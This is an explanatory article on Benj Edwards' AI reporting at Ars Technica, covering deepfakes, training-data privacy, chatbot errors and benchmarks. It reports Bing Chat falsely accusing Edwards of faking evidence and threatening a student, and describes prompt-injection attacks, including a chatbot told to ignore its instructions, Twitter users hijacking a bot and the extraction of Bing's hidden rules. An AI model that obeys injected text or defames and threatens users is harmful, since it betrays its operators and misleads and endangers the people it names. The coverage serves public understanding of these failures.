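# Benj Edwards' AI reporting at Ars Technica, 2022–2026

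## From technology history to the AI beat

Benj Edwards is an American technology journalist and a historian of computers and video games. He covered artificial intelligence for Ars Technica, Condé Nast's technology news site, from August 2022 until early 2026, when the site dismissed him over quotations that an AI tool had made up, as Talking Biz News reported in *Ars Technica fires reporter for AI-fabricated quotes*. Ars Technica writes for readers familiar with computers and science, and some of its staff have research training in the subjects they cover. Wikipedia's article *Ars Technica* names a health reporter with a doctorate in microbiology and a science editor who used to be a postdoctoral researcher. Edwards' background was instead in technology history, and he had spent seventeen years writing about old machines before he took the AI job.

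### Old computers

Edwards started the blog Vintage Computing and Gaming on 2 November 2005 because he was angry about a games console. The Generation NEX was marketed as able to run cartridges made for Nintendo's 1980s console, and gaming sites were praising it, though their writers had clearly never used one. Edwards got one of the first units, thought it was terrible and wrote a long review saying so. Kotaku, Joystiq and several other blogs linked to his review and then began citing one another. Within a day or two, that single post had made the console's faults common knowledge, and within weeks a prominent online shop dropped the product. Edwards recounted the episode ten years later to McCracken (2015), in *VC&G Interview*, and called it a startling lesson in how news on the internet worked.

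Edwards also wanted to preserve the history of computing. He had been collecting computers since he was twelve because he thought history would suffer if everybody threw their old ones away. In his first post, he wrote that people were living through "the most important and exciting transition in human history" as computers became part of everything, and that somebody would later want to know how it had happened. In *Vintage Computing and Gaming is 20*, Edwards (2025) stood by that judgement but admitted that in 2005 he had expected the change to be mostly for the good.

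Edwards had no training as a journalist and no degree. Talking Biz News reported, when he moved to Ars, that he had graduated from North Carolina State University, but he told McCracken that he attended and never finished. He learned journalism by pitching stories. He began with a column on old game advertisements in late 2006, then wrote a feature for his own blog on why Super Nintendo consoles turn yellow, for which he phoned a professor of plastics. In late 2007 he sent McCracken, then an editor at PC World, an unsolicited piece on the ten worst PC keyboards of all time. It became one of the most popular stories the magazine's site had run, and he went on to write for Macworld, Wired and others.

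Edwards' own site lists hundreds of his publications, many of them slideshows and anniversary pieces with titles like "7 Forgotten Apple II Gaming Classics". The better ones took more research. When he wrote about the game Lunar Lander for McCracken's site Technologizer, he could find no account of its origins online or in any book, so he tracked down and interviewed the people who had programmed the various versions. For obscure subjects, he often had to guess at a name in a phone book and call a stranger. McCracken praised his persistence on the blog's tenth birthday, though as Edwards' editor and friend he was not a neutral judge. Before Edwards covered AI, his reputation rested on first-hand interviews with people nobody else had thought to call.

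A second theme in the list is the survival of records. Edwards published "Why History Needs Software Piracy" in 2012 and "Where Online Services Go When They Die" in 2014, and in 2018 he made a podcast episode on "The Future of Trust".

None of this paid well. In January 2017 Edwards told his readers that freelance budgets were falling and his line of work was not sustainable, and a few days later he began asking them for direct support. In February 2020 he became a full-time staff writer at How-To Geek, a site of practical advice on phones, computers and software. The site also let him write about history, and in *Wowzers! 46 More How-To Geek History Articles*, Edwards (2021) put the total at about 66 history pieces in some seventeen months. He was an associate editor at How-To Geek by the time Ars hired him, according to Talking Biz News. He came to the AI beat after two and a half years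 of salaried daily web publishing.

### The deepfake article of October 2020

A deepfake is a recording or picture in which a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, has changed a person's face or voice or generated the entire scene. In 2020, most of the worry about deepfakes concerned politics and the news. Edwards (2020) worried about their effect on the historical record in *Fake video threatens to rewrite history. Here’s how to protect it*, an article for the business magazine Fast Company.

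His argument starts from how historians tell a real document from a forged one. They ask where it came from and check whether it fits with everything else that survives from the period. Forgers could always beat this test with enough time, money and skill, but those requirements kept their numbers down. Edwards expected AI tools to remove them. He also thought the second check was failing at the same time, because so much of the recent record exists only online, where sites close, archives break and comment sections vanish. Volunteers and the nonprofit Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, were preserving much of what was left.

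Together, the two let a forger fabricate historical context to support a forgery. Edwards called this a historical context attack. In his example, set in 2045, someone presents a video of George W. Bush meeting Osama bin Laden in 2001. It comes with dozens of fake news articles from the time, each in the style of its supposed author, and a fake evening news segment with Dan Rather. A historian can object that the newspapers' archives hold no such articles. The person presenting the video answers that somebody deleted them, which is plausible because so many pages are missing from the archives. One such case is manageable, but Edwards imagined millions a day.

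He called the result "post-history", a period in which the record is so full of fabrication that it becomes meaningless, and compared it to a "cultural singularity" tearing a hole in history from which no truth comes out intact. The image is closer to a black hole than to the singularity usually meant in writing about AI, when machines overtake human intelligence. He thought the harm could occur even if most people didn't believe the fakes, because people who didn't understand the technology would start to doubt everything and those who did would stop caring.

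Two scholars have argued against predictions of this kind. Abe Gibson, a historian at the University of Texas at San Antonio, points out that observers feared for historical evidence when earlier technologies arrived and were wrong each time. Habgood-Coote (2023), a philosopher, argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* that manipulated photographs are an old problem, and that a recording's trustworthiness depends a lot on social norms about how people make and use recordings. Both are good replies to anyone who thinks forgery is new, but Edwards did not think so. His case rests on how cheaply forgeries can be made and in what volume, which the precedents address less well. Gibson also wants historians to defend the record actively, and expects that they may have to vouch for physical archives.

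Edwards listed seven possible measures and admitted that some were more practical than others. He wanted more money for archives and better software for spotting fakes, though he quoted Microsoft's view that fakes would inevitably beat conventional detection. Social media companies could remove suspicious material if they could agree on what counts as suspicious. He included the sixth measure, banning the tools, mainly to argue against it. He thought a ban would hobble artists and drive the software to places where nobody could study it.

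Edwards was more interested in proving where a file came from. Adobe, Twitter, the New York Times, the BBC and others had set up the Content Authenticity Initiative, which proposed attaching encrypted labels to files to show who made them and whether anyone had altered them. Edwards liked the idea but saw weaknesses in it. Labels that name a creator could endanger people under authoritarian governments, so the scheme was optional. That meant a forger could take an unlabeled file and add a label after forging it.

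He himself preferred a universal timestamp. Whenever a camera, phone or computer saved a file, it would calculate a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The device would send only the hash to a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers so that no one can quietly revise an old entry, and the ledger would record the time. If someone later cropped or retouched the picture, the software would enter a new hash that referred to the old one. Anyone who doubted a file could recalculate its hash and look up when it first appeared in the ledger.

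A match proves only that the file existed by a certain date, and Edwards acknowledged that deepfakes would get timestamps too. The scheme is useful against backdating, because a video supposedly from 2001 is suspect if its hash first appears in 2045. It depends on nearly every device and website taking part, since any copy that a non-participating service compresses will have a different hash and no link to the original. For older material, Edwards proposed a "cryptographic ark", a digitized collection of twentieth-century films, books, music and software, all timestamped before the forging tools became good. He suggested 1 January 2022 as the date, and OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 that April.

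### The hiring and the technology of 2022

Ars hired Edwards to cover AI and machine learning from the end of August 2022, as the trade notice confirms. *Benj Writes Tech History at Ars Technica* (Edwards, 2023) gives his first title as "AI and Machine Learning Reporter", and by November 2025 he was Senior AI Reporter. His own site now lists him as a former Senior AI Reporter, with the dates 2022–2026. The claims that he originated the beat at Ars, was first with several AI stories and coined "cultural singularity" rest on his own biography.

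He started at a busy time. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, both new that year, are image generators, models that make pictures from written descriptions such as "an astronaut riding a horse." OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, where it could refuse requests. Stable Diffusion was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its parameters, the numbers a model acquires in training, and run it at home. (An open-weight model's developer may still keep the training data private.) The developer cannot take the model back once people have their own copies, and Edwards had seen much the same difficulty in 2020 with banning deepfake tools.

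ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), followed at the end of November. NPR (2025) recalled its release as the time OpenAI dazzled the world. An LLM is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "The capital of France is", it calculates how likely each possible continuation is. The program adds "Paris", by far the most likely, then repeats the calculation with the longer text, and can produce whole essays this way. The procedure doesn't check sentences against the facts, so an LLM can produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Most people call these errors hallucinations, though Edwards preferred "confabulation".

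Prompt injection, another term that recurs in his work, is text that makes a language model follow someone else's instructions instead of its operator's. For example, a shop might instruct its chatbot to discuss only shoes, but a customer could get it to write a poem about pirates by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. This can work because the model receives both the shop's instructions and the customer's message as text, with no reliable barrier between them. The poem is harmless, but the risk is greater with an AI agent, a language model set up to take actions such as submitting code or publishing posts. An agent that reads its owner's email might find a hidden line telling it to forward private files, and do it.

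### What he carried over from 2020

In roughly his first eight months at Ars, Edwards also wrote 23 pieces on technology history or nostalgia. In June 2023 he published an essay there about buying the 22-volume World Book, a printed encyclopedia that cost $1,200 according to Boing Boing (2023). His reason was the one he had given in Fast Company. Futurism quotes him on AI tools that could pollute "our online spaces (and our historical records)" with convincing fakes, and on the comfort of a reference work that nobody can tamper with after printing, which made the encyclopedia a household version of the cryptographic ark. He said he was still optimistic but bought the books in case he was wrong.

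By September 2024 Edwards had turned from forged evidence to real evidence that people refuse to accept, a situation he called the "deep doubt" era. As The Hustle's *What's the 'deep doubt' era?* explains, the phrase builds on the "liar's dividend", law professors Danielle Citron and Bobby Chesney's term for how convincing fakes help anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine recording. During that year's presidential campaign, Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of Kamala Harris's large rally crowds were fake, a case that *Deepest Fakes* (2026), an article in the George Washington Law Review, also cites. Edwards advised looking for credible sources and for other pictures, angles and reports that back up the first one. Historians use the same method, which he had feared in 2020 would soon stop working.

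Events in 2025 bear out part of Edwards' Fast Company forecast. That autumn, OpenAI's Sora 2 let ordinary phone users make realistic videos. WBUR (2025) reported that people made so many fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that within two weeks OpenAI and King's family announced a ban on using his likeness. Fox News at first covered some AI-made clips about food stamps as though they were real. *The Deepfakes We Warned About Are Here* (2026), a blog post that revisits its author's 2019 warnings, concludes that deepfakes now both mislead people and weaken their confidence in true information, which matches the present-day part of the forecast. Edwards also described forged archives so numerous that historians can no longer do their work. Neither the King videos nor the food stamp clips came with forged documents to support them, but he set his imagined scenes in 2030 and 2045.

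His remedy had also changed by then. In May 2025, writing about a new generation of AI video, Edwards put little weight on evidence inside the file. When anyone can make a realistic clip for $1.50, he argued, "the credibility of the source becomes our primary anchor to truth". The blogger Hoizey (2025), in *AI video just took a startling leap in realism. Are we doomed?*, agreed with the passage but doubted that people check the credibility of a source that flatters them. Edwards had conceded the same point five years earlier, when he wrote that even skeptics accept a falsehood if it suits their worldview, so he knew about this weakness in his later advice.

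By the blog's twentieth anniversary, in November 2025, he was writing one or two posts a day for Ars and felt "constantly torn between celebrating and criticizing" the technology he covered. He found it useful and technically interesting but also "ethically dubious on many levels". His last two employers had both turned down editorials he offered them on predatory business practices in the tech industry, and he eventually published one on his own blog in January 2025. He wrote that he meant to keep the blog going as an archive of "human-curated knowledge" at a time when people could not tell what was real.

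## Reports on how AI systems behaved

Many of Edwards' stories at Ars started when somebody tried a new AI system and got a result its developer hadn't planned. On his site, Edwards claims "the first news stories" on five such subjects: private medical photos in training data, the first copyright for AI-generated art, deepfakes made from social media photos, prompt injection, and the vulnerabilities of Microsoft's Bing Chat. Other outlets covered the same events, several of them crediting Ars, and their accounts support his claims about copyright and prompt injection. He was probably first with the medical photos too, but the deepfake claim is wrong as he words it, and the Bing claim is unconfirmed.

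### Image generators in 2022

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Many of those used to train Stable Diffusion and some of its rivals came from LAION, a nonprofit whose LAION-5B dataset has 5.8 billion image-text pairs. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* explains that the dataset holds links to images, not the images themselves. LAION takes the links from Common Crawl, another nonprofit that copies large parts of the web, and sorts them without considering whether a picture is private or copyrighted.

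In September 2022 an artist who goes by Lapine searched for herself in the LAION-5B dataset using Have I Been Trained, a site that looks for matches to an uploaded picture. She found two photos of her face that her surgeon had taken in 2013 while treating her for a rare genetic condition. She had signed a form restricting them to her medical file, according to PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022). The surgeon died in 2018, and nobody knows how the photos got onto the web.

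Ars interviewed Lapine and did its own search of the dataset. Biometric Update's *Private medical record photos spotted in biometrics training dataset* reports that the search confirmed that her two photos were there and found "thousands of similar patient medical record photos". This was the most valuable part of the story, because it showed that Lapine's case was not isolated. It didn't show that all the other patients had been wronged, since some may have agreed to publication, and Ars wrote only that each picture "may" have a similar questionable status.

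*Incident 465* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the Ars story as its only report on the case. PetaPixel and Biometric Update also drew on Ars. The Decoder instead based its undated article on Lapine's tweet of 16 September and did not mention Ars.

Lapine had trouble finding anyone who would take responsibility. A LAION engineer suggested that she ask whatever site hosted the photos to remove them. LAION's policy was to delete a link only if the image came with identifying details such as a name, and hers didn't. The Decoder adds that removing an image from a model after training is complicated, if not impossible. The question of who was responsible came up again in 2024, when photos of real children in LAION-5B caused alarm. Fortune (2024) quoted LAION's promise to do its part and Common Crawl's director, who had said that filtering the material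 was LAION's job.

The copyright story also dates from September 2022. Kris Kashtanova, a New York artist, announced on Instagram that the US Copyright Office had registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. Gizmodo's *Artist Claims First U.S. Copyright for Graphic Novel Featuring AI Art* credits Ars with spotting the post first. Popular Science's *Graphic novel with AI-generated art gets unprecedented copyright* gives slightly weaker credit, to "Ars Technica and elsewhere". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images* describes the registration as believed to be the first in the United States for a work made with a generative AI tool.

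Gizmodo obtained the public record of the registration and found that it didn't mention AI and listed Kashtanova as the sole author. A lawyer who examined the filing for Gizmodo thought the question of AI had never been put directly to the official who approved it. Kashtanova claimed to have been open about using AI, and had put Midjourney's name on the cover.

In October the Copyright Office told Kashtanova that it was starting to cancel the registration, and on 21 February 2023 it announced a narrower one. Nixon Peabody (2023), another law firm, explained that the new registration covered Kashtanova's text and the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not the Midjourney images. Edwards' biography still calls the case "the first generative AI copyright", although the remaining copyright excludes what the AI generated.

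In December 2022 Edwards reported on fake images made from social media photos. They relied on Dreambooth, a technique that teaches an image generator what a particular person or pet looks like from a handful of pictures. Somebody had adapted it to Stable Diffusion and released the code. Ars tried the method on "John", an invented man whose source photos were also AI-generated, so the demonstration embarrassed no real person. According to Daily Kos' *Those awesome photos you posted of yourself can now be manipulated*, Edwards warned that people could use the technique to make realistic mugshots or lewd scenes and send them anonymously to a victim's employer.

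But people had been making fakes from social media photos for almost five years by then. Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018) relayed a report from the site Motherboard about people who took social media photos of women they knew and put their faces into pornographic videos. *Naked 'deepfake' photos of thousands of women shared online* (Singh, 2020) reported fake nude images of more than 100,000 women. The Independent published it in the same month that Fast Company published Edwards' own piece on deepfakes.

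In 2018, face-swappers needed a large library of photos and an existing video to paste the face into. By December 2022, Dreambooth could place a person in a new scene using only a few photos. Edwards may have been the first to report on this narrower development, but no independent account confirms it.

### Prompt injection

Simon Willison, a software developer and independent researcher, coined the term "prompt injection" on his blog on 12 September 2022, about two weeks after Edwards joined Ars. He was writing about examples that Riley Goodside, a data scientist, had posted of the technique working on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model older than ChatGPT. In one of them, a translation program wrote whatever Goodside wanted.

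On Thursday, 15 September 2022, Twitter users tried prompt injection on a bot that promoted remote work. The bot ran on GPT-3 and replied to tweets automatically, so anyone could send it text. Some users got it to accept blame for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. When asked for a threat against the president, it answered that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". Edwards' story appeared the next day with comments from Willison (Willison, 2022).

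Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot to Claim Responsibility* says Ars was the first to notice the prank. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352* lists, in order, a research paper on hand-written attacks against language models, Willison's post, Edwards' story and one from The Register. On this evidence, Edwards was the first to cover prompt injection for a news outlet. Anyone following Goodside or Willison already knew about it, but Edwards had found a case that people outside that small group could understand.

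According to Gizmodo, Willison said by the end of the week that his amusement was turning into "genuine concern", partly because an attacker could use plain English and needed no programming skill. People had suggested fixes, such as putting quotation marks around the acceptable instructions or using a second AI to look for attacks, but none looked permanent. Five months later, Microsoft released a search engine with the same weakness.

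### Bing Chat in February 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. The company called it an "AI copilot for the web" and estimated that half of the world's ten billion daily searches went unanswered. Edwards reported the launch that day. In *Notes from Bing Chat*, Willison (2024) gives the dates of this story and those that followed.

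On 10 February Edwards reported that prompt injection had exposed the chatbot's hidden instructions from Microsoft. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, argued that the model was unlikely to have made them up, because several people had used different approaches and got practically the same text. According to BGR, a Microsoft spokesperson then confirmed that the instructions were real and that the name Sydney, which appeared in them, was an internal code name.

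BGR credits The Verge and Reddit users with revealing the rules and doesn't mention Edwards. Willison's timeline lists Edwards' story first, but Willison compiled it for a talk with Edwards and didn't set out to establish who was first.

The next story, on 14 February, reported that Bing Chat rejected the article of 10 February when shown it. Tech Newsday's *Bing Chat AI gives irrelevant replies to ArsTechnica Article* (2023) quotes replies that called the article "not accurate" and said Ars had a "history of spreading misinformation and sensationalism". When invited to check other publications, the chatbot dismissed their coverage as a hoax too.

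Gareth Corfield, a journalist at the Telegraph, then discussed the new article with Bing Chat. The chatbot replied that Edwards had faked his screenshots, and called him "the culprit and the enemy" and "a liar and a fraud". It specified that the accusation was against him and not against Ars. On 15 February Corfield tweeted that he was beginning to worry about Edwards' "virtual safety".

Harrison Dupré, in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist*, checked the accusations for Futurism on 17 February and called them baseless. The article describes no test of the screenshots, but Microsoft had confirmed the central fact in Edwards' reporting, that the instructions were real. Harrison Dupré was also struck that nobody had asked for the abuse. Experts had warned that people would deliberately use chatbots to produce misinformation, but Corfield had asked a search engine a fairly simple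 question and got false allegations about a named reporter.

Edwards blamed Microsoft. In two Twitter posts on 16 February, since deleted, he called it "deeply unethical" to give "a superhuman liar the authority of a $1 trillion company", and "deeply manipulative" to let people think that Bing Chat had feelings. The second complaint was a good one, but it fits badly with his own headlines, in which Bing Chat "spills its secrets" and "loses its mind". A reader who saw only those would picture a person having a breakdown. "Liar" has a similar problem because it implies an intention to deceive. By April he was arguing for the term "confabulation", which doesn't.

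Edwards' transcripts were easier to believe because other people were getting similar ones. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* lists several examples from that week. The chatbot told journalists at The Verge that it had spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, which it almost certainly couldn't do, and professed its love for Kevin Roose of the New York Times. In November 2022, a user in India had already posted replies on Microsoft's support forum that included "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) couldn't verify them, but Microsoft said it had begun testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020. So many separate accounts leave no serious doubt that the system could produce hostile and false replies.

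Screenshots don't show how often Bing Chat abused users, because people post their strangest conversations. The rate could have been high or very low. Bing Chat generated this objection itself when the Associated Press asked for comment. Its reply, reproduced in Willison (2023), included a request not to "cherry-pick the negative examples". A fair estimate would need a random sample of all conversations, which only Microsoft had. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* gave some figures, including that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, but that doesn't measure how many users were abused.

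The screenshots were even less useful for finding the cause. Microsoft said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. The company limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. Willison suspected the training instead. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly by having people choose the best responses, and he wondered whether Microsoft had skipped this step and relied on written instructions, including one to give entertaining replies. He offered this as a theory and had no inside information.

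One of Willison's examples is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's account. A student who had helped to expose the rules asked Bing Chat for its honest opinion of him. It searched the web, found his tweets about the rules, and told him, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". This appears to have been its first answer in the conversation, so the length of the conversation can't have been the cause. Copying the student's tone might still have contributed, because his question had raised the possibility of harm.

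Edwards and Willison returned to the episode on 19 November 2024 in a live discussion for Ars called "Bing Chat: Our First Encounter with Manipulative AI". In 2023 Edwards had called Microsoft's presentation of the product "manipulative", but the title applies the word to the AI. They also discussed how Anthropic, a rival developer, had designed the personality of its chatbot Claude. By then companies planned a chatbot's personality in advance. Willison's notes are among the best records of the episode, though he was involved in Edwards' reporting, having commented in his stories since the first one on prompt injection.

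### Two later cases with ChatGPT

In August 2023 Edwards wrote about an Iowa school district that was using ChatGPT to decide which books to remove from its libraries. A law required the district to remove any book with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act", so it asked ChatGPT whether particular books contained one. Edwards quoted Willison, who thought that anyone who often used language models would see at once that the answers were unlikely to be reliable. OpenAI didn't disclose what it had trained the model on, so the district couldn't know whether the model had processed the full text of a given book.

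Unlike the Bing transcripts, this documents a bad way of using the system, and the criticism holds even if ChatGPT was right about every title. Somebody would have to read the books to find out how many it got wrong. Asking ChatGPT about each book several times would also help, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

Edwards came closest to identifying a cause in the other story, from early December 2024. ChatGPT was stopping with an error when it should have produced certain names, including David Mayer, Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. If the models had been unable to produce the names, the API should have failed too, so OpenAI had almost certainly added the block to the ChatGPT app.

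The headline on Edwards' story claimed "we know why". Many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. ChatGPT made false claims about Hood, an Australian mayor, in 2023, and he settled with OpenAI out of court. A filter against further defamation is therefore the most likely explanation, though it doesn't account for all of the names. Such a filter can't distinguish the person who complained from others with the same name.

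## Model comparisons and explanations of how chatbots work

Edwards could publish a screenshot to prove that a chatbot had given a strange reply, but he needed more evidence to judge whether one chatbot was better than another or whether a chatbot had gotten worse.

### Was GPT-4 getting worse?

In July 2023 Edwards covered a dispute over whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. A study claimed that ChatGPT was declining, but Edwards noted in his headline that "some experts aren't convinced". He quoted Willison, who suspected that users were noticing more of the model's flaws now that the novelty had worn off. Willison was more bothered by the lack of release notes, which left programmers building on a system that changed every few months without explanation.

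A fair test would require asking the old and new versions the same questions many times and grading all the answers by the same standard. Even then, a lower score could come from a change in behavior, such as formatting answers differently, rather than a loss of ability.

Willison (2025) noted two years later that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, but he was writing about one that was true. A botched upgrade to the software that runs Anthropic's models had lowered the quality of Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for 56.5 hours in August 2025. Anthropic has said that it doesn't change a model's parameters after release without changing the version number, so users can be right about a decline even when the model itself is the same. This doesn't settle the argument about GPT-4, but it is a good reason for reporters to look into such complaints.

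### Votes instead of benchmarks

A standard benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by votes instead. A visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site then reveals which models they were. It turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, where beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

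1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them, while one rated 10 points above wins only about 51%. The top-ranked model can therefore lose almost half of its contests with the runner-up.

In March 2024 Edwards reported that Claude 3 had passed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena for the first time, under a headline that began "The king is dead". Willison told him it was reassuring that the best available models now came from a company other than OpenAI, though rivals had needed a year to catch up. The ranking was good evidence that OpenAI had lost its clear lead, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 was finished, since a few points can decide first place. Both developers have since released several newer generations of models, and by late 2026 models often work for hours as agents, which nobody can judge by comparing two short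 replies.

By July 2024 Edwards was arguing that votes on sites like Chatbot Arena, which measure people's subjective experience, were a better way to judge new models than the usual benchmarks. He wrote that those benchmarks "aren't necessarily scientifically sound" and don't convey what a chatbot is like to use. He suggested calling the subjective approach "vibemarking".

Arena voting has several advantages over benchmarks. Benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, which lets the model answer from memory, and no fixed list covers everything people ask. Arena voters ask their own questions and don't know whose model they are judging, so a company's reputation is less likely to sway them.

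But voters who don't know the answer to a question have to judge the replies by how they sound. People who grade answers during training often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). They also prefer replies that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes. Arena voters do much the same job, so they probably have the same preferences. A chatbot that convincingly invents a court case could beat one that admits it can't find any. Vibemarking is a good measure of which chatbot people like, but it may favor chatbots that make things up, the fault Edwards set out to explain in 2023.

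### Defining "open source AI"

In August 2024 Edwards reported on a draft definition of "open source AI" from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software. OSI had been working on it for about a year and had reached draft 0.0.9. Ordinary software is open source if anyone may read, change and share the code. For AI, the hard question was whether developers of open-weight models also had to share their training data to qualify.

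The draft required that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Developers had to release the code and parameters under an approved license. They did not have to release the training data, but they had to describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system" from the same or similar data.

The OSI argued that people who modify an existing model don't need the data it was trained on. Dreambooth supports this, because it could add a new face to Stable Diffusion with a handful of pictures. The OSI also pointed out that privacy rights and other laws often limit data sharing. Willison was disappointed at first but came to see the exemption as pragmatic. No model trained entirely on openly licensed data came close to the leading open-weight ones, so a stricter definition would have excluded every popular model.

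The exemption does more harm to the freedom to study a model. The OSI itself acknowledged that training data helps people understand a system's biases. Lapine found her medical photos because LAION's dataset was searchable, and even a detailed written description of the data would probably not have revealed them.

### Why chatbots make things up

Edwards' best-known explanatory article, "Why ChatGPT and Bing Chat are so good at making things up", appeared in April 2023, when people had begun to complain that ChatGPT was defaming them. Willison helped review it.

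Edwards explained next-word prediction with a nursery rhyme. Given "Mary had a", GPT-3 usually continues with "little lamb", probably because its training data contains the rhyme thousands of times. Given "In the hospital, Mary had a", it continues with something like "baby" or "series of tests". The model answers factual questions the same way. The likely continuation is true if the training data repeats the fact often enough, but even when the fact is missing, some continuation is still more likely than the others.

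*ChatGPT confabulates, an example*, a February 2023 blog post, describes a test in which ChatGPT confabulated. When asked how Cuba's inhabitants had reacted when the Vikings landed there, ChatGPT replied that there was no evidence of any landing. But when asked about "Nash's newsvendor impossibility theorem", it accepted the premise and explained the theorem, although the mathematician John Nash had nothing to do with it. One commenter suggested that the false attribution was plausible because the other words in the phrase often occur near Nash's name.

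### The argument over "confabulation"

Edwards thought "hallucination" was a bad name for chatbots' false statements because it treats the software as if it were human. He also worried that it let companies blame their models for faulty output. He proposed "confabulation", which in people means convincingly filling a gap in memory without intending to deceive. He admitted that ChatGPT doesn't work like a brain and that his word was "similarly imperfect", but preferred it because "there's a creative gap-filling principle at work".

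Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, praised the article but was impatient with the debate over terminology. He agreed that a language model has no intentions, but he thought new users needed a warning and that "ChatGPT will lie to you" would reach them faster than an explanation of psychiatric terms. He is probably right about a warning label. However, "lie" doesn't help anyone guess which answers are likely to be false, whereas a reader who thinks of the model as having gaps will be more careful with obscure subjects.

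The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu made a different objection that month in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting*. They considered "confabulation" the more apt of the two medical terms, but thought both wrongly implied a malfunction. They argued that ChatGPT is working as designed when it gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion. They preferred "bullshitting", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished from lying because a liar knows the truth and leads people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Even if software can't have that attitude, its designers can show it by building software to impress people without taking care that it is accurate. "Bullshitting" addresses Edwards' worry about responsibility better than his own term does, because "confabulation" still sounds like something that happens to the model.

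Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words. In their account, a metaphor works when something familiar helps people understand something less familiar. It fails if the two are too dissimilar, if nobody can say which parts correspond, or if the familiar thing is unclear. They argue that "confabulation" is unclear because psychologists and philosophers disagree about what it covers. They allow that Edwards could avoid this problem by using the word only for false memories. But people who confabulate in that sense misremember events in their own past, and a chatbot has no such past.

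The second half of this argument is too strict. Edwards had said outright that ChatGPT doesn't work like a brain, and his comparison needed only one resemblance, the plausible invention that fills a gap in knowledge. Pantsar and Fabry themselves say that a good metaphor doesn't have to match at every point. They are more convincing when they ask what anyone would lose by giving up mental metaphors for these errors. The term "factual mistake" is accurate and avoids psychology, though it doesn't explain how the mistake came about.

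Edwards did not coin the term "confabulation", though his biography says that he "popularly coined" it. On the forum LessWrong, catubc (2022) wrote a glossary entry for the word, *Confabulation*, on 18 November 2022, the day after publishing a post that applied it to GPT-3. Three days after ChatGPT's release, the philosopher P.D. Magnus asked it about a colleague and got a false account of where the colleague had studied. In *This robot confabulates like a human*, Magnus (2022) also noted that the errors were worst on subjects that people had discussed a little but not much. *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023), published less than three weeks before Edwards' article, made nearly the same case for the word as he did, including the comparison with people with memory loss and the point that chatbots don't intend to deceive.

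The claim that Edwards "popularly coined" the term "confabulation" is reasonable if it means that he helped make it popular. Pantsar and Fabry treat him as a leading advocate of the term and quote him at length. *Confabulation* (2024), a paper on the possible value of such errors, confirms that the term had become a preferred alternative in public debate, but cites other writers for the reasons. Researchers mostly kept using "hallucination".

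### What later research added

Edwards' account explains where a false answer comes from, but not why a chatbot so rarely answers "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

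They trace such errors to both main stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a large body of text, and they prove that it will make errors even if the text contains none. The proof links writing true statements to telling them apart from false ones. In a collection that is half true statements and half random false ones, the statements can be sorted by how probable the model makes each one. The share of false statements the model writes will be at least about twice the share that this method sorts wrongly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the method can do little better than chance on those missing from the training text. It is then wrong nearly half the time, which puts the model's error rate on those birthdays close to 100%. The same reasoning covers facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get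 at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, which fits what Magnus had noticed.

The second stage is supposed to reduce these errors, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above one half. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. Their argument supports Edwards' distrust of benchmarks in 2024, though he hadn't given this reason for it.

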